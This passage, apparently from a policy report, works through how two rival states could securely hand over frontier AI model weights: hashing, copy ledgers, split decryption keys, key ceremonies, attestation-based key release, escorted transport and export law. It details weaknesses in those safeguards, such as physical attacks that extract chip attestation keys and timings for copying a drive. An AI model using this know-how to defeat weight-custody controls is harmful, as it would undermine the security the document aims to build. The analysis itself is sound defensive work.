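Shavit is similarly cautious about hardware. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, although most such attacks leave damage that a later inspection could find. A chipmaker that cooperates with its government could also put a backdoor in the official software, which would leave no such damage.

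Alternatively, each state could bring its own machine. Both would read and encrypt the same weights, and the inspectors would compare the results. Encryption normally uses fresh random values, which a rigged machine could choose so that they secretly encoded part of the key. If the states fix these values by rule, for example by using the block number with a key that is never reused, both machines must produce identical output, so the inspectors would notice any deviation. Each state then has to trust only its own equipment for the comparison. However, State B's machine would have read the entire model, so State A could never let it leave the shielded room intact. Limiting State B's machine to the outer layer of encryption would avoid this, but the machine would then receive only encrypted data and could not verify the model.

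The remaining option is to record commitments now and recompute later. In the running example, monitored machines at the deployment site will decrypt the weights anyway, and they can compare the hash with State A's commitment. Shavit would also have the developer keep a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, to show how the model was produced. Repeating the whole run from the transcript is unworkable because it would take as much computing as the original, the developer would have to reveal its secrets, and the result would probably differ slightly. Checking a transcript with less computing and without exposing it is one of the technical problems that Shavit's design leaves unsolved.

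Re-computation also happens after the fact. The prospect of a check next week deters the kind of government Shavit assumes, which breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, but not one that plans to leave the agreement as soon as it has what it wants.

| Method | What it can establish before departure | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly inspected machine | The encrypted data came from files that match the reference hash | That the machine has no hidden flaw or leak |
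| Independent machines | The same, with each state trusting its own equipment | That the partner's machine kept nothing |
| Later re-computation | Only that the sender is tied to one file | Whether that file is the declared model, until the check |

For the running example, a jointly inspected machine followed by a second check on arrival seems best. State B's inspectors can hash the encrypted drive with their own equipment, which exposes no secrets, and the check at the deployment site would reveal a false match if the machines there are sound. Independent machines would give State B somewhat more certainty at departure, but State A is unlikely to accept the drawbacks.

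The rules of Thiergart and colleagues require a constant escort in the protected area for anyone without the top clearance. Foreign inspectors could accept this. But the rules also ban cameras and microphones there, and the inspectors will probably want a recording. The states would have to agree on a wired camera that records to a sealed device and cannot capture the screens.

### The first count of copies

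All three methods check only the copy on the drive. They can't rule out that State A has made another copy, so the parties also need a record of every copy at the training site when the drive leaves.

In the simplest case, the site has one stored copy at the start and two at departure, the original and the encrypted copy on the drive. A real training site will have more. RAND's list recommends regular backups of model weights, which is sensible for a company, but under the agreement each backup is another copy to monitor. The states could do without a backup once the model is in use, since each site's copy can replace the other's. Until then, without a backup, losing both the original and the drive would mean training the model again.

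The count should also include earlier checkpoints and compressed versions. A compressed version, or a checkpoint from the day before training ended, may be almost as good as the final model. RAND's list also recommends a central inventory, but only of models in production, which could leave out these copies. Copies in the memory of running chips need a separate entry because a busy site may have dozens and the number changes hourly.

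For each storage device, the ledger should record which versions of the weights were stored on it, who is responsible for it, and when staff erased it. Inspectors can compare the entries with the devices they find in the building, but they cannot use the ledger to rule out that someone deliberately copied the weights before encryption and took the copy elsewhere.

### Errors that show up later

Manifests probably become invalid most often because someone corrects a file after it has been hashed. For example, an engineer might notice a wrong setting in the configuration file and fix it before encryption. When the hash is checked in State B three days later, it doesn't match, and nobody there can tell whether the change was a correction or sabotage. Any change after the freeze should therefore restart the procedure with a new manifest. The hash check won't detect a change made before hashing,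 because the manifest will match the altered file.

A drive with undeclared capacity is harder to notice. Flash drives contain spare memory that the attached computer cannot reach, and a modified drive may contain much more. Filling the drive and reading it back confirms that it has at least the stated capacity but cannot rule out more. Inspectors can X-ray the drive, or choose it at random from a larger batch and dismantle some of the others. Encrypting the files before copying them keeps readable weights out of the hidden memory, although that memory could still carry data that was there from the start. Ordinary erasure at the deployment site may also miss the hidden memory and leave data on the drive.

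Temporary copies often come from software that staff overlooked. A storage system may take automatic snapshots, a backup program may run overnight, and a machine that crashes may save its memory to disk. Staff who find such a copy the same day can record and erase it. Otherwise, State B's inspectors may find it months later, and State A will have to convince them that it was an accident without a record to support the claim.

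## Dividing the decryption key between the parties

Anyone with the encrypted drive and its 32-byte key has the model. The two states must therefore agree on who keeps the key, how it reaches the deployment site and what must happen before anyone uses it.

The key should travel separately from the drive, because one ambush would otherwise capture both. This also lets the states hold the key back until the drive has arrived and both sides have examined it. If the drive goes missing, they can destroy the key so that it can't leak later to a thief who has kept the encrypted weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, warns that thieves may wait for such a leak. Each drive should also have a new key, so that a leaked key exposes only one delivery.

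In the running example, State B obviously should not hold the whole key. State A should not hold it either, because with the whole key and a few minutes alone with the drive, it could make an unmonitored copy.

### Two shares or several

In the simplest scheme, each state has one share and both are necessary. The key K is a string of 256 bits. State A holds a random string K_A of the same length, State B holds K_B, and

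K = K_A XOR K_B.

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, the four-bit shares 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the key, even with more computing power, because each of the 16 possible keys goes with exactly one value of the missing share. Cutting the key in half would be worse, since each state would know 128 of the 256 bits and need to guess only the other 128.

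The weakness of this scheme is that losing either share loses the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that tolerates losses, because any sufficiently large group of holders can recover the secret. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 9 and any two shares should be enough to recover it. Whoever divides the secret picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

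f(x) = 9 + 5x mod 17,

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each holder receives one point on the line. The first share is f(1) = 14. The next is f(2) = 19, which leaves 2, and a third holder could have f(3) = 24, which leaves 7. The secret is the value at zero, which on a straight line is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2:

2·14 − 2 = 26, which is 9 mod 17.

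The shares 2 and 7 also work, but the formula becomes 3·2 − 2·7 = −8, which is again 9 mod 17. A holder who knows only that f(1) = 14 can't rule out any secret from 0 to 16, because each one has a slope that gives f(1) = 14. Real systems use much larger numbers, and they use a parabola instead of a line when three shares are required.

If two rival states each appoint five key holders and any six of the ten can open the drive, State A's five need only one accomplice among State B's. It is safer for the states to split the key between them by XOR, and for each to divide its share among its five holders so that any three can recover it. State A would then have to corrupt three of State B's holders.

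| Arrangement | What State A needs to open the drive without State B's consent | Losses that make the key unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| One share per state | State B's share | Either share |
| Any six of ten holders, five from each state | One of State B's holders | Any five shares |
| Both states, each through three of its five holders | Three of State B's holders | Three shares in the same state |
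| Any two of three, with a neutral third party | The neutral party's share | Any two shares |

Nesting also makes accidents less likely to prevent decryption. If each share has an assumed 2% chance of being unavailable when the drive arrives, a scheme with one share per state fails in about 4% of deliveries, while the nested scheme fails in about one in 6,400. These figures assume that losses are independent, which they wouldn't be if a state kept all five of its shares in one safe.

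### Who has already seen the key

Neither scheme helps if somebody knew the complete key before it was divided. In the textbook version, a dealer generates the key, calculates the shares and hands them out. The dealer could keep a copy of the key, or one could remain on the dealer's computer. Two states that distrust each other have no obvious choice of dealer.

Instead of generating a key and then splitting it, the two states can generate the shares directly. Each state's equipment produces its own random string, and the key is the XOR of the two. If at least one string is truly random and the other state has not seen it, the key is unpredictable, so each state has to trust only its own generator. But if State B saw K_A before producing K_B, it could choose K_B to give any key it liked, including one that its intelligence service already had. Both states should therefore exchange hashes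 of their shares before either share leaves its device. If the combined key doesn't work at the destination, the hashes also show whose share was wrong.

No person has to see the complete key under this arrangement, but the encryption machine at the training site must join the shares. It must then hold the key in memory from the start of encryption to the end of the trial decryption, which takes about 80 minutes at the speeds assumed earlier. Cryptographers have methods for calculating with a divided key without joining it, but these are much too slow for 2 TB and would still leave readable weights in the receiving machine.

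With the two layers of encryption proposed for the drive, the states could either divide both keys or each hold one whole key, State A's for the inner layer and State B's for the outer. If each held one whole key, the keys would never have to be brought together, but either state could read the weights if it knew of a flaw in the product used for the other layer. If both keys were divided, each state would hold one share per layer, so a state that had broken one layer would still lack the key to the other. Dividing both keys would add only 64 bytes of shares.

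### The key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which people create or use an important key in front of witnesses. The best-documented ceremonies protect the internet's address system. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to that system, adds digital signatures so that a computer looking up a website can detect a forged answer. These signatures all trace back to a single root key. Since 2010, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the system, has held ceremonies to use this key about four times a year, alternating between sites in California and Virginia.

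The root key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must normally attend each key ceremony. Each volunteer has the physical key to a safe-deposit box containing smart cards that help activate the HSM. ICANN employees open the safes, an administrator reads the script aloud, and a witness records the time of each step. ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the script, logs and recordings so that people who were not there can look for irregularities.

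The volunteers' cards only authorise the HSM to act. The module holds the whole key, so someone who defeated it would not need the volunteers. ICANN's original design used true secret sharing to split the key protecting the backups, so that any five of seven other volunteers could recover it. The two states need secret sharing throughout, because at least one of them would have a laboratory that could take an HSM apart.

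In February 2020 ICANN postponed a key ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled open a safe whose lock had failed. Two months later the pandemic prevented most of the volunteers from travelling, so some sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN and watched by video. ICANN also produced signatures covering nine months instead of the usual three. The community could accept this because it broadly trusts ICANN, but a state could not post its key share to the other state. Each side therefore needs enough holders to meet its own quorum even when some can't travel.

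For the running example, the ceremony would take place in the shielded room where staff encrypt the drive:

1. **Agree on the script.** The states settle every command, the names of those present and the grounds for stopping.
2. **Check the equipment.** Each state brings an HSM that it bought itself. Witnesses from both sides record the serial numbers and check the hash of the encryption machine's software.
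3. **Generate the shares.** Each HSM produces one random share per layer, and the states exchange the hashes.
4. **Join and encrypt.** The HSMs pass the shares to the encryption machine over short cables that both sides can see. The machine writes the drive and tests it.
5. **Divide again.** Each state splits its own shares among its five key holders, out of the other's sight.
6. **Clear the machine.** Staff cut the power and dismantle the encryption machine, and both sides watch them destroy its memory.
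7. **Sign the record.** Both states sign a log that lists the hashes of the shares and of the encrypted drive, and each keeps a copy.

The ceremonies cannot be streamed publicly, so each state needs its own full recording. With four releases a year, the states would hold as many ceremonies as ICANN does.

The shares then have to reach State B. They are small enough to send over any network, but an eavesdropper could record the message, copy the encrypted drive, and wait for a quantum computer that can break the message's encryption. Many public-key methods now in use would be vulnerable, while AES-256 is expected to remain secure. State A can avoid this risk by having its key holders carry its share in an HSM, on a different route from the drive. If it sends the share over a network instead, it should use a method designed to resist quantum computers.

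### Releasing the key to an approved machine

An HSM can withhold its share until certain conditions are met. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker then needs permission under the device's policy rather than knowledge of the key. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore decrypt the model. Each state should require several of its own officials to approve an edit, and the other state should have no part in administering the device.

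The most useful condition is attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it runs. A processor that supports attestation contains a private signing key, usually installed or derived at manufacture. It also provides an enclave, a protected area of memory that the machine's operating system is not supposed to be able to read. (A "weight enclave" in the SL5 draft is instead part of a building.) When software starts in the enclave, the processor hashes it and signs the hash. A verifier can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

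NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, written for model owners who don't control the machines, describes how to use that statement to decide whether to release a key. The verifier sends the machine a new random number. The machine returns evidence from its processor and its graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation when a model runs), tied to that number so that nobody can replay an old answer. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values and rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. The key service sends the key through an encrypted channel into protected memory only after the check succeeds.

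OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a pre-1.0 standard for locking weights to approved hardware, works in much the same way. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026). The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware evidence that the key service should accept. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The service encrypts the key so that only the machine that supplied the evidence can read it, which stops an impostor from collecting the key by forwarding another machine's valid evidence.

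Siddique ran a small demonstration in which the service released a placeholder key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and no protected hardware, so it tested only the logic of the release decision. OPAQUE also claims to have run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, according to Help Net Security, but the public tests skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs.

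Requiring two signatures on a policy does not divide the key, because the custodian's service in the arrangement that Siddique describes can release the complete key. A custodian in State B would therefore have to be trusted not to take it. The two states could adapt the method by each running their own service. Both services would check the same machine, and each would encrypt its own share of the key to that machine. The shares would first be combined inside the machine's protected memory, and neither state would see the other's share.

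Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for a key service: the cloud provider's own system, a machine belonging to the model's owner, and the enclave itself. They read RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the third, with a key that is generated inside the enclave and never leaves it. That suits a developer worried about its own administrators, but it would be a poor choice for the running example, because neither state would hold a share of the key and everything would depend on a chip in State B. Separate key services would be better, and the states can adopt another of the paper's suggestions by keeping them switched off except when a delivery is due. With a handful of deliveries a year, an attacker would have little time to probe them.

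Both states also need to know that the approved software does not leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would let every party read the source code, which is possible because the program that loads the model need not contain any secrets. But if only one state compiled the code, it could add code that the other had not read. With a reproducible build, each state compiles the code separately, and the hashes of the two files must match. The states must also remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start an earlier version with a known flaw, pass attestation, and use the flaw to take the key.

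Attestation identifies software but does not establish that it is safe. Siddique notes that an approved program can still export weights if it has a function for doing so. Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler attack, in which an attacker extracts data by combining individually authorised operations, and find that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

The example model also needs at least 11 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, because one holds less than a tenth of its weights. The services must check every GPU before releasing a share. The weights pass over connections between the GPUs while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of such connections outside the scope of their paper, but the SL5 draft would require them to be encrypted.

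### Physical attacks on attestation

All of this assumes that the signing key has stayed inside the chip. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that undermine this assumption if an attacker can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both insert a device between the memory modules and their slots. The processors encrypt this memory, but under a given key, identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and the attacks use this pattern to extract secrets. Fixing the problem requires redesigning the encryption engine inside the processor, so a software update can't fully repair chips already installed. The TEE.fail team put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000.

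According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the secrets that TEE.fail recovered included a key that Intel's processors use to certify their attestations. With such a key, State B could sign a statement describing a protected machine and send it from an ordinary one. State A's service would find the signature valid and release its share of the decryption key, giving State B the complete decryption key in readable form. GPUs may also be vulnerable. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the protected area of the main processor for part of their security.

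Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these features to resist physical attacks of this kind, though AMD has introduced mitigations for some related attacks on memory. Their position is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, because the attacker has to install a device by hand and, as *TEE Anchor* observes, a well-guarded data centre makes that harder. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) builds on the same idea by seeking assurance that a protected machine is running in a data centre. In the running example, though, State B controls the guards and can let its technicians in, so proof that the machine is in State B's data centre would do little to reassure State A.

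Guards do not protect against attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates such an attack on an older generation of AMD server processors, extracting the secret the chip uses to derive its attestation keys.

The states should therefore treat attestation as a supplement to inspection. State A's inspectors could choose the machines at random from a larger delivery, record the identity of every chip and keep the machines under joint guard from then on. If the key services accepted only the recorded chips, a signing key stolen from another machine would be useless, and State B would have to attack one of the recorded machines while the inspectors watched it.

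Better hardware would help, but it is years away. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips with tamper protection wherever data exists in readable form, possibly including circuits that erase secrets when someone breaks in. They also want buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. Even then, both states would depend on the chip's manufacturer, which has to keep its signing keys safe and may answer to one of the two governments.

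### Refusals, lost shares and joined keys

Once the shares are joined, whoever controls the machine can use the key, so the division no longer protects anything. WCM tries to extend control beyond that moment by requiring the software to renew its permission regularly. If permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe its key. Siddique cautions that the software's report that it has done this does not prove that the memory is clean. Wiping the key also would not recover weights that someone had already copied in readable form. Dividing the key has no effect on copies elsewhere, such as the original in State A or a forgotten backup.

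Each state can veto decryption until the shares are joined. The veto is meant for cases where a seal is broken or a hash doesn't match, but a state can also use it to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. If the software must renew its permission every day, State A can switch off a model that State B's ministries have come to depend on. The agreement should list the grounds for refusing and set a deadline for giving them. A neutral third party with one of three shares could break a deadlock, but it could also open the drive with either state without the other's knowledge, so rival states would probably prefer to keep the veto.

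If the key holders lose too many shares, nobody can decrypt the delivered copy, but the states can send another as long as State A still has the original. That would require another ceremony and another journey, about three days' work under the earlier assumptions. State A should therefore keep the original at least until the deployment site has loaded and checked the copy. The key holders should then destroy their shares promptly, because anyone who copied the encrypted drive on the way could use enough of those shares to decrypt it.

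## Escorting the drive and recording custody

The escorts take charge of a locked, sealed container, and none of them has a share of the key. They have to keep anyone from opening, copying or swapping the drive on the way, and produce a record of the journey that two suspicious governments will both accept.

### The transport plan

Governments have rules for handing classified equipment to each other. Under the US Department of Defense's *Transmission to Foreign Governments*, a contract that involves classified freight must either contain detailed instructions for the move or require a transportation plan that both governments approve before release. The plan lists the delivery points, carriers, storage places, route and security at overnight stops. It also includes the name of the official who will accept the material and each escort's clearance and identity number, and describes how the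 escorts will deal with port security and customs.

These rules come from DoD 5200.1-R, a regulation that the Department of Defense replaced in 2012 with a four-volume manual, DoDM 5200.01. The manual's third volume covers transfers to foreign governments. Private contractors follow a separate federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. The old regulation is still a good model for a plan, but an official writing a real plan would need the latest version of the manual.

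For two rival states, the plan should also name reserve escorts, a reserve vehicle and the airports to which the aircraft may divert. These airports should preferably all be in State A or State B, since a landing elsewhere would bring in a third country's police and customs. The plan needs a return route in case State B refuses the drive on arrival. Under a similar provision in the US rules, the parties agree on return methods when they first release the material.

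### The journey

The running example assumes a 12-hour journey. With a direct flight, it might look like this, with all times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) so that a change of time zone cannot create a false gap in the record:

| Time (UTC) | Stage | State that provides protection |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | Escorts sign for the container at the training site | State A |
| 05:30 | Convoy leaves by road | State A |
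| 07:00 | Escorts load the container onto the aircraft | State A |
| 08:00 | Take-off | State A |
| 13:30 | Landing and border formalities | State A |
| 14:00 | Escorts move the container to a second vehicle | State B, once loading ends |
| 14:45 | Convoy leaves by road | State B |
| 16:30 | Arrival at the deployment site | State B |
| 17:00 | Site staff sign for the container | State B |

At the training site, the escorts from both states watch staff close the container, check its number against the plan and sign for it. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires every exit to have a vestibule with interlocking doors and sensors that prevent one person from following another. If the vestibule admits one person at a time, whoever carries the container will be alone with it between the doors. The site could let two people through together, or pass the container through a hatch with an escort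 on each side.

The escorts search the vehicle together before loading it. During the trip, two escorts who aren't driving sit where they can see the container. They report to a duty officer in each capital at fixed times, so that a missed report prompts a call within minutes. The host state normally has to provide armed protection, because few governments would allow a rival's armed guards on their roads. State A's escorts in State B therefore serve as witnesses, and they couldn't stop State B's police from taking the container by force.

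A direct flight avoids overnight stops, which are the least secure part of a long journey. If a stop is unavoidable, the container needs a guarded room with alarms. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a government standard for protected material in locked containers in an unoccupied room, under which guards respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. At 2 GB/s, a thief who had already connected the drive could copy 1.8 TB in that time, or 90% of the encrypted model. Two escorts should therefore stay awake beside the container all night.

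### Two people from two states

Two-person integrity works only if each person can see what the other is doing and would recognise a wrong action. A guard who is asleep, or who has never seen the container's seals, does not meet this requirement. In the two-nation form, every pair must also include one person from each state, so two colleagues from the same intelligence service are never alone with the drive. Escorts from different states can still collude.

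Four escorts, two from each state, can form two mixed pairs that each work six hours of the 12-hour journey. The states could draw the pairs by lot on the morning of departure to make collusion harder. If each state keeps a pool of six qualified escorts, there are 36 possible mixed pairs, so an escort planning a theft would not know in advance whom to recruit. NIST also suggests rotating duties in its discussion of dual authorisation.

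The draft's personnel rules apply to the buildings at either end. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people present at all times in a Red Zone, their term for an area where protected information may be stored or processed. Every job has one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for the custodians of weights. Two people must approve an operation on the weights, and one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The developer can enforce this rule with software that requires both approvals, or by dividing a secret, as with the key shares.

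Vetting becomes stricter with each level. Everyone fills in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the developer also interviews the candidates and their references. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. They must report foreign contacts at SenL-3 and above, and give notice of travel at SenL-4 and above. Custodians at SenL-5 also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. Vetting is somewhat easier for states because they can use their own police and intelligence files, but this gives neither side much reason to trust the other's escorts.

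A mixed pair might not satisfy the draft's requirement for two authorised people, because State B's escort would not hold a SenL-5 clearance from State A's developer. Unless the states recognise each other's clearances, the smallest acceptable group at the training site is two SenL-5 custodians and State B's escort. The roles are reversed at the deployment site. Three people are harder to fit through a vestibule, but the extra witness adds little other difficulty.

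### When responsibility passes

Under the US rules, the recipient government designates a representative in writing and confirms that this person has the right clearance. The representative signs a receipt for material at any classification level and assumes full security responsibility for it. In the recipient's country, a US official normally receives the shipment first and arranges the transfer, but an escort authorised to transfer custody can deliver it directly to the representative on arrival.

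A US official watches the loading until the transfer. If the handover at a US port is delayed, the official must return the material to the shipper's secure storage, keep it separate under constant guard, or use the storage facility in the plan. Overseas shipments travel on ships or aircraft owned or chartered by one of the two governments or registered in one of the two countries, unless a senior official approves another carrier. If the recipient finds in the shipping documents that the material was transferred to a carrier outside the plan, it must report the transfer.

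The two states can borrow most of this, but a single receipt would end State A's role when State B signed, leaving State B alone with the drive. The agreement should therefore separate the duty to protect the container from custody, which is the right to hold or move the drive. The duty passes to State B when the container is secured in the vehicle at State B's airport, while custody stays joint until staff have erased the drive. By signing, State B becomes answerable for an ambush on its roads but does not gain the right to dismiss State A's escorts.

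### The custody record

The escorts make an entry in the custody record whenever the container changes place, vehicle or shift. The following entry covers the move from the aircraft to the road vehicle in State B, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Delivery and entry number | Delivery 3, entry 8 |
| Start and end (UTC) | 12 May 2027, 14:02 to 14:11 |
| Place | Stand 41, State B airport |
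| Event | Container moved from aircraft to road vehicle |
| Item | Container C-117; drive S-20446, number copied from entry 1 |
| Condition | Seal numbers match entry 7; no visible damage |
| Escorts on duty | A-2 and B-1; container in sight of both throughout |
| Other people within reach | Loadmaster (State A); driver (State B) |
| Duty to protect | Passes from State A to State B at 14:11 |
| Departures from the plan | Two minutes late; steps not in position |
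| Hash of entry 7 | 9c41…e07b |
| Signatures | A-2, B-1, State A's transfer officer, State B's representative |

The field for other people is easy to forget, but investigators would need it first. The escorts should never leave the field for departures from the plan blank. If nothing unusual happened, they write "none" so that a reader can tell an uneventful handover from an unfinished entry.

Each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If someone later alters entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the value in entry 4. A forger would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. To detect this, the escorts send the full hash of each new entry to both duty officers, who store it out of the escorts' reach. The hashes cannot expose an entry that was false when the escorts wrote it, so the parties have to rely on the two signatures and whatever the seals and sensors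 show.

### Export law

A drive that leaves the country may need an export licence even if its owner keeps it throughout. Stony Brook University's *International Transfers (Shipping, Hand-Carry & Electronic Transfers)* tells researchers that taking a storage device out of the United States is an export, although many items need no licence. Whether a licence is needed depends on the contents as well as the device, so if State A is the United States, its lawyers must examine the drive, the weights and the security modules that carry the key shares.

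For 22 months, US regulations contained a specific control on model weights. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains the rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released in January 2025. It created a category called 4E091 for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with an exemption for models less powerful than the best open one. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, would therefore cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

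6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies headquartered in 18 allied and partner countries if they stored the weights securely. Officials would normally refuse a licence for companies headquartered elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also had a transport clause, but it covered chips. It required approved data-centre operators to keep a chain of custody, protect shipments against tampering, inspect them on arrival and report any theft or loss within 30 days. That deadline would be far too slow for a carrier drive, because the states may have to destroy the key the same day. The rule would also have barred people who had worked for the governments of arms-embargoed countries, including China, from unescorted access to these data centres, so an escort from such a government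 could have entered only under supervision.

The control never had much practical effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a new one formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the related control on weights produced abroad with US technology was also removed. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau states that it never enforced the old rule. The new rule focuses on chips and remote access to them, so the machines at the deployment site may need a licence even when the weights don't.

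In between, the government showed that it could control a particular model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on its recipient. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them within a country. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government withdrew the requirement 18 days later, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

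The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary, attributes the June action to powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the bureau told Congress the action had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one. As of late 2026, no standing US licence requirement applies specifically to model weights, but officials can still impose one on a named developer by letter, and the general rules on embargoed countries and prohibited end users still apply. Because a letter could arrive after the key ceremony, the plan should include a legal check on the morning of departure, and preferably a licence or written assurance covering the whole delivery.

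Under US rules, carrying unclassified software or technology abroad does not count as an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard, unless the plan is to store it in an arms-embargoed country or Russia. Handing over the means of decryption then needs the same permission as exporting the readable file. For a permitted destination, the step that needs permission could therefore be the release of the key shares rather than the flight. Lawyers would have to decide whether a key divided between two governments fits the definition of end-to-end encryption, which does not allow third parties to have the means of decryption. The exclusion would not apply if State B were China.

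### What a diplomatic bag would offer

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) forbids the receiving state to open or detain a diplomatic bag, which can be a crate as well as a pouch. Countries on the route must give it the same protection, and nobody may arrest the courier. The bag must carry visible external marks and may contain only diplomatic documents or articles for official use. In 1984 British customs officers at Stansted Airport did not have to treat two crates as diplomatic bags because they lacked the proper marks. The officers opened the crates and found a kidnapped former Nigerian minister, Umaru Dikko.

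In the running example, State A could send the drive as a diplomatic bag to its embassy in State B. State B's customs officers would then have no right to open it, and State A would have a clear legal complaint if they did. But State B's inspectors would have no right to open it either, so if State A swapped the drive on the way, it could cite the Convention to keep them from looking inside. A bag also belongs to one state, which is hard to reconcile with joint custody, and a commercial developer's model may not qualify as an article for official use. The protection is purely legal, so a government willing to break the agreement could X-ray, delay or steal the bag and deny having done so.

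A better solution is to protect the escorts and write separate rules for the container. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors the same personal inviolability as diplomats. An agreement on model weights could do the same for escorts, and forbid anyone from opening the container unless both states consent and have representatives present.

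### When something goes wrong

The escorts need rules they can follow at the roadside. Either senior escort can stop the journey, but both states must agree to resume it. Either state can also cancel the delivery by destroying at least three of its own five key shares, so neither has to trust the other's claim to have destroyed anything.

| Event | Who decides | Does the transfer continue? | Key shares |
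|---|---|---|---|
| Late vehicle | Senior escorts for the first two hours, then both duty officers | Yes, or it restarts another day | Keep |
| Sick escort | Both duty officers | Yes, if a fit escort from each state remains | Keep, unless one state was alone with the container |
| Customs demand | Officials named in the plan, then both governments | It waits; the container returns if the demand stands | Destroy if anyone opens or removes the container |
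| Accident | Senior escorts at the scene, then both duty officers | Only if the container is intact and stayed in sight of both states | Destroy if either state lost sight of it |
| Gap in the record | Both duty officers | Only after both accept an explanation | Destroy if independent evidence cannot close the gap |

If the vehicle is late, the escorts wait with the container inside the site or aboard the aircraft. They may use the reserve vehicle, which both sides have already searched, but not one offered by local officials. If they miss the flight, the container goes back into jointly guarded storage.

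Assuming each of the four escorts has a 2% chance of falling ill on a journey, there is about an 8% chance that at least one will. At four deliveries a year, that would happen roughly once every three years. The other escort from the same state must then stay on duty until a reserve arrives, because no mixed pair is possible without that person. If both escorts from one state fall ill together, the journey stops at once, since somebody may have poisoned them. As a simple precaution, escorts can eat different meals, as airline pilots often do.

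If a customs officer demands that the container be opened, the escorts keep it shut, show the officer the agreed papers and call the officials named in the plan. They can allow an inspection of the outside. The customs service belongs to one of the two governments, so if the demand continues after this call, that government has decided to insist on it, and arguing with the officer is pointless. In State B, the container should then go back on the aircraft. If officers take it away, both states should destroy their shares without waiting to learn whether anyone opened it.

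After an accident, injured people come first, and firefighters or police may have to move the container before anyone can sign for it. If one escort from each state stayed with the container, they can transfer it to the reserve vehicle after both duty officers agree. If the escorts were unconscious or the drive is missing, the key shares must be destroyed. The search for a missing drive should still continue, because a recovered drive may show what happened and somebody could discover a flaw in the encryption years later.

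**A gap in the record.** Suppose entry 5 ends at 09:10 and entry 6 begins at 09:25. The duty officers first look for an ordinary cause, such as a wrong clock or a late signature, and compare the entries with their own call logs. Fifteen minutes is slightly too short to copy the whole encrypted model at 2 GB/s, but a thief could swap the drive for a dummy in much less time. The receiving staff would discover the dummy, but the thief would already have the encrypted original. Staff must therefore read the whole record before the key holders release any shares, while destroying the shares can still help keep the model unreadable.

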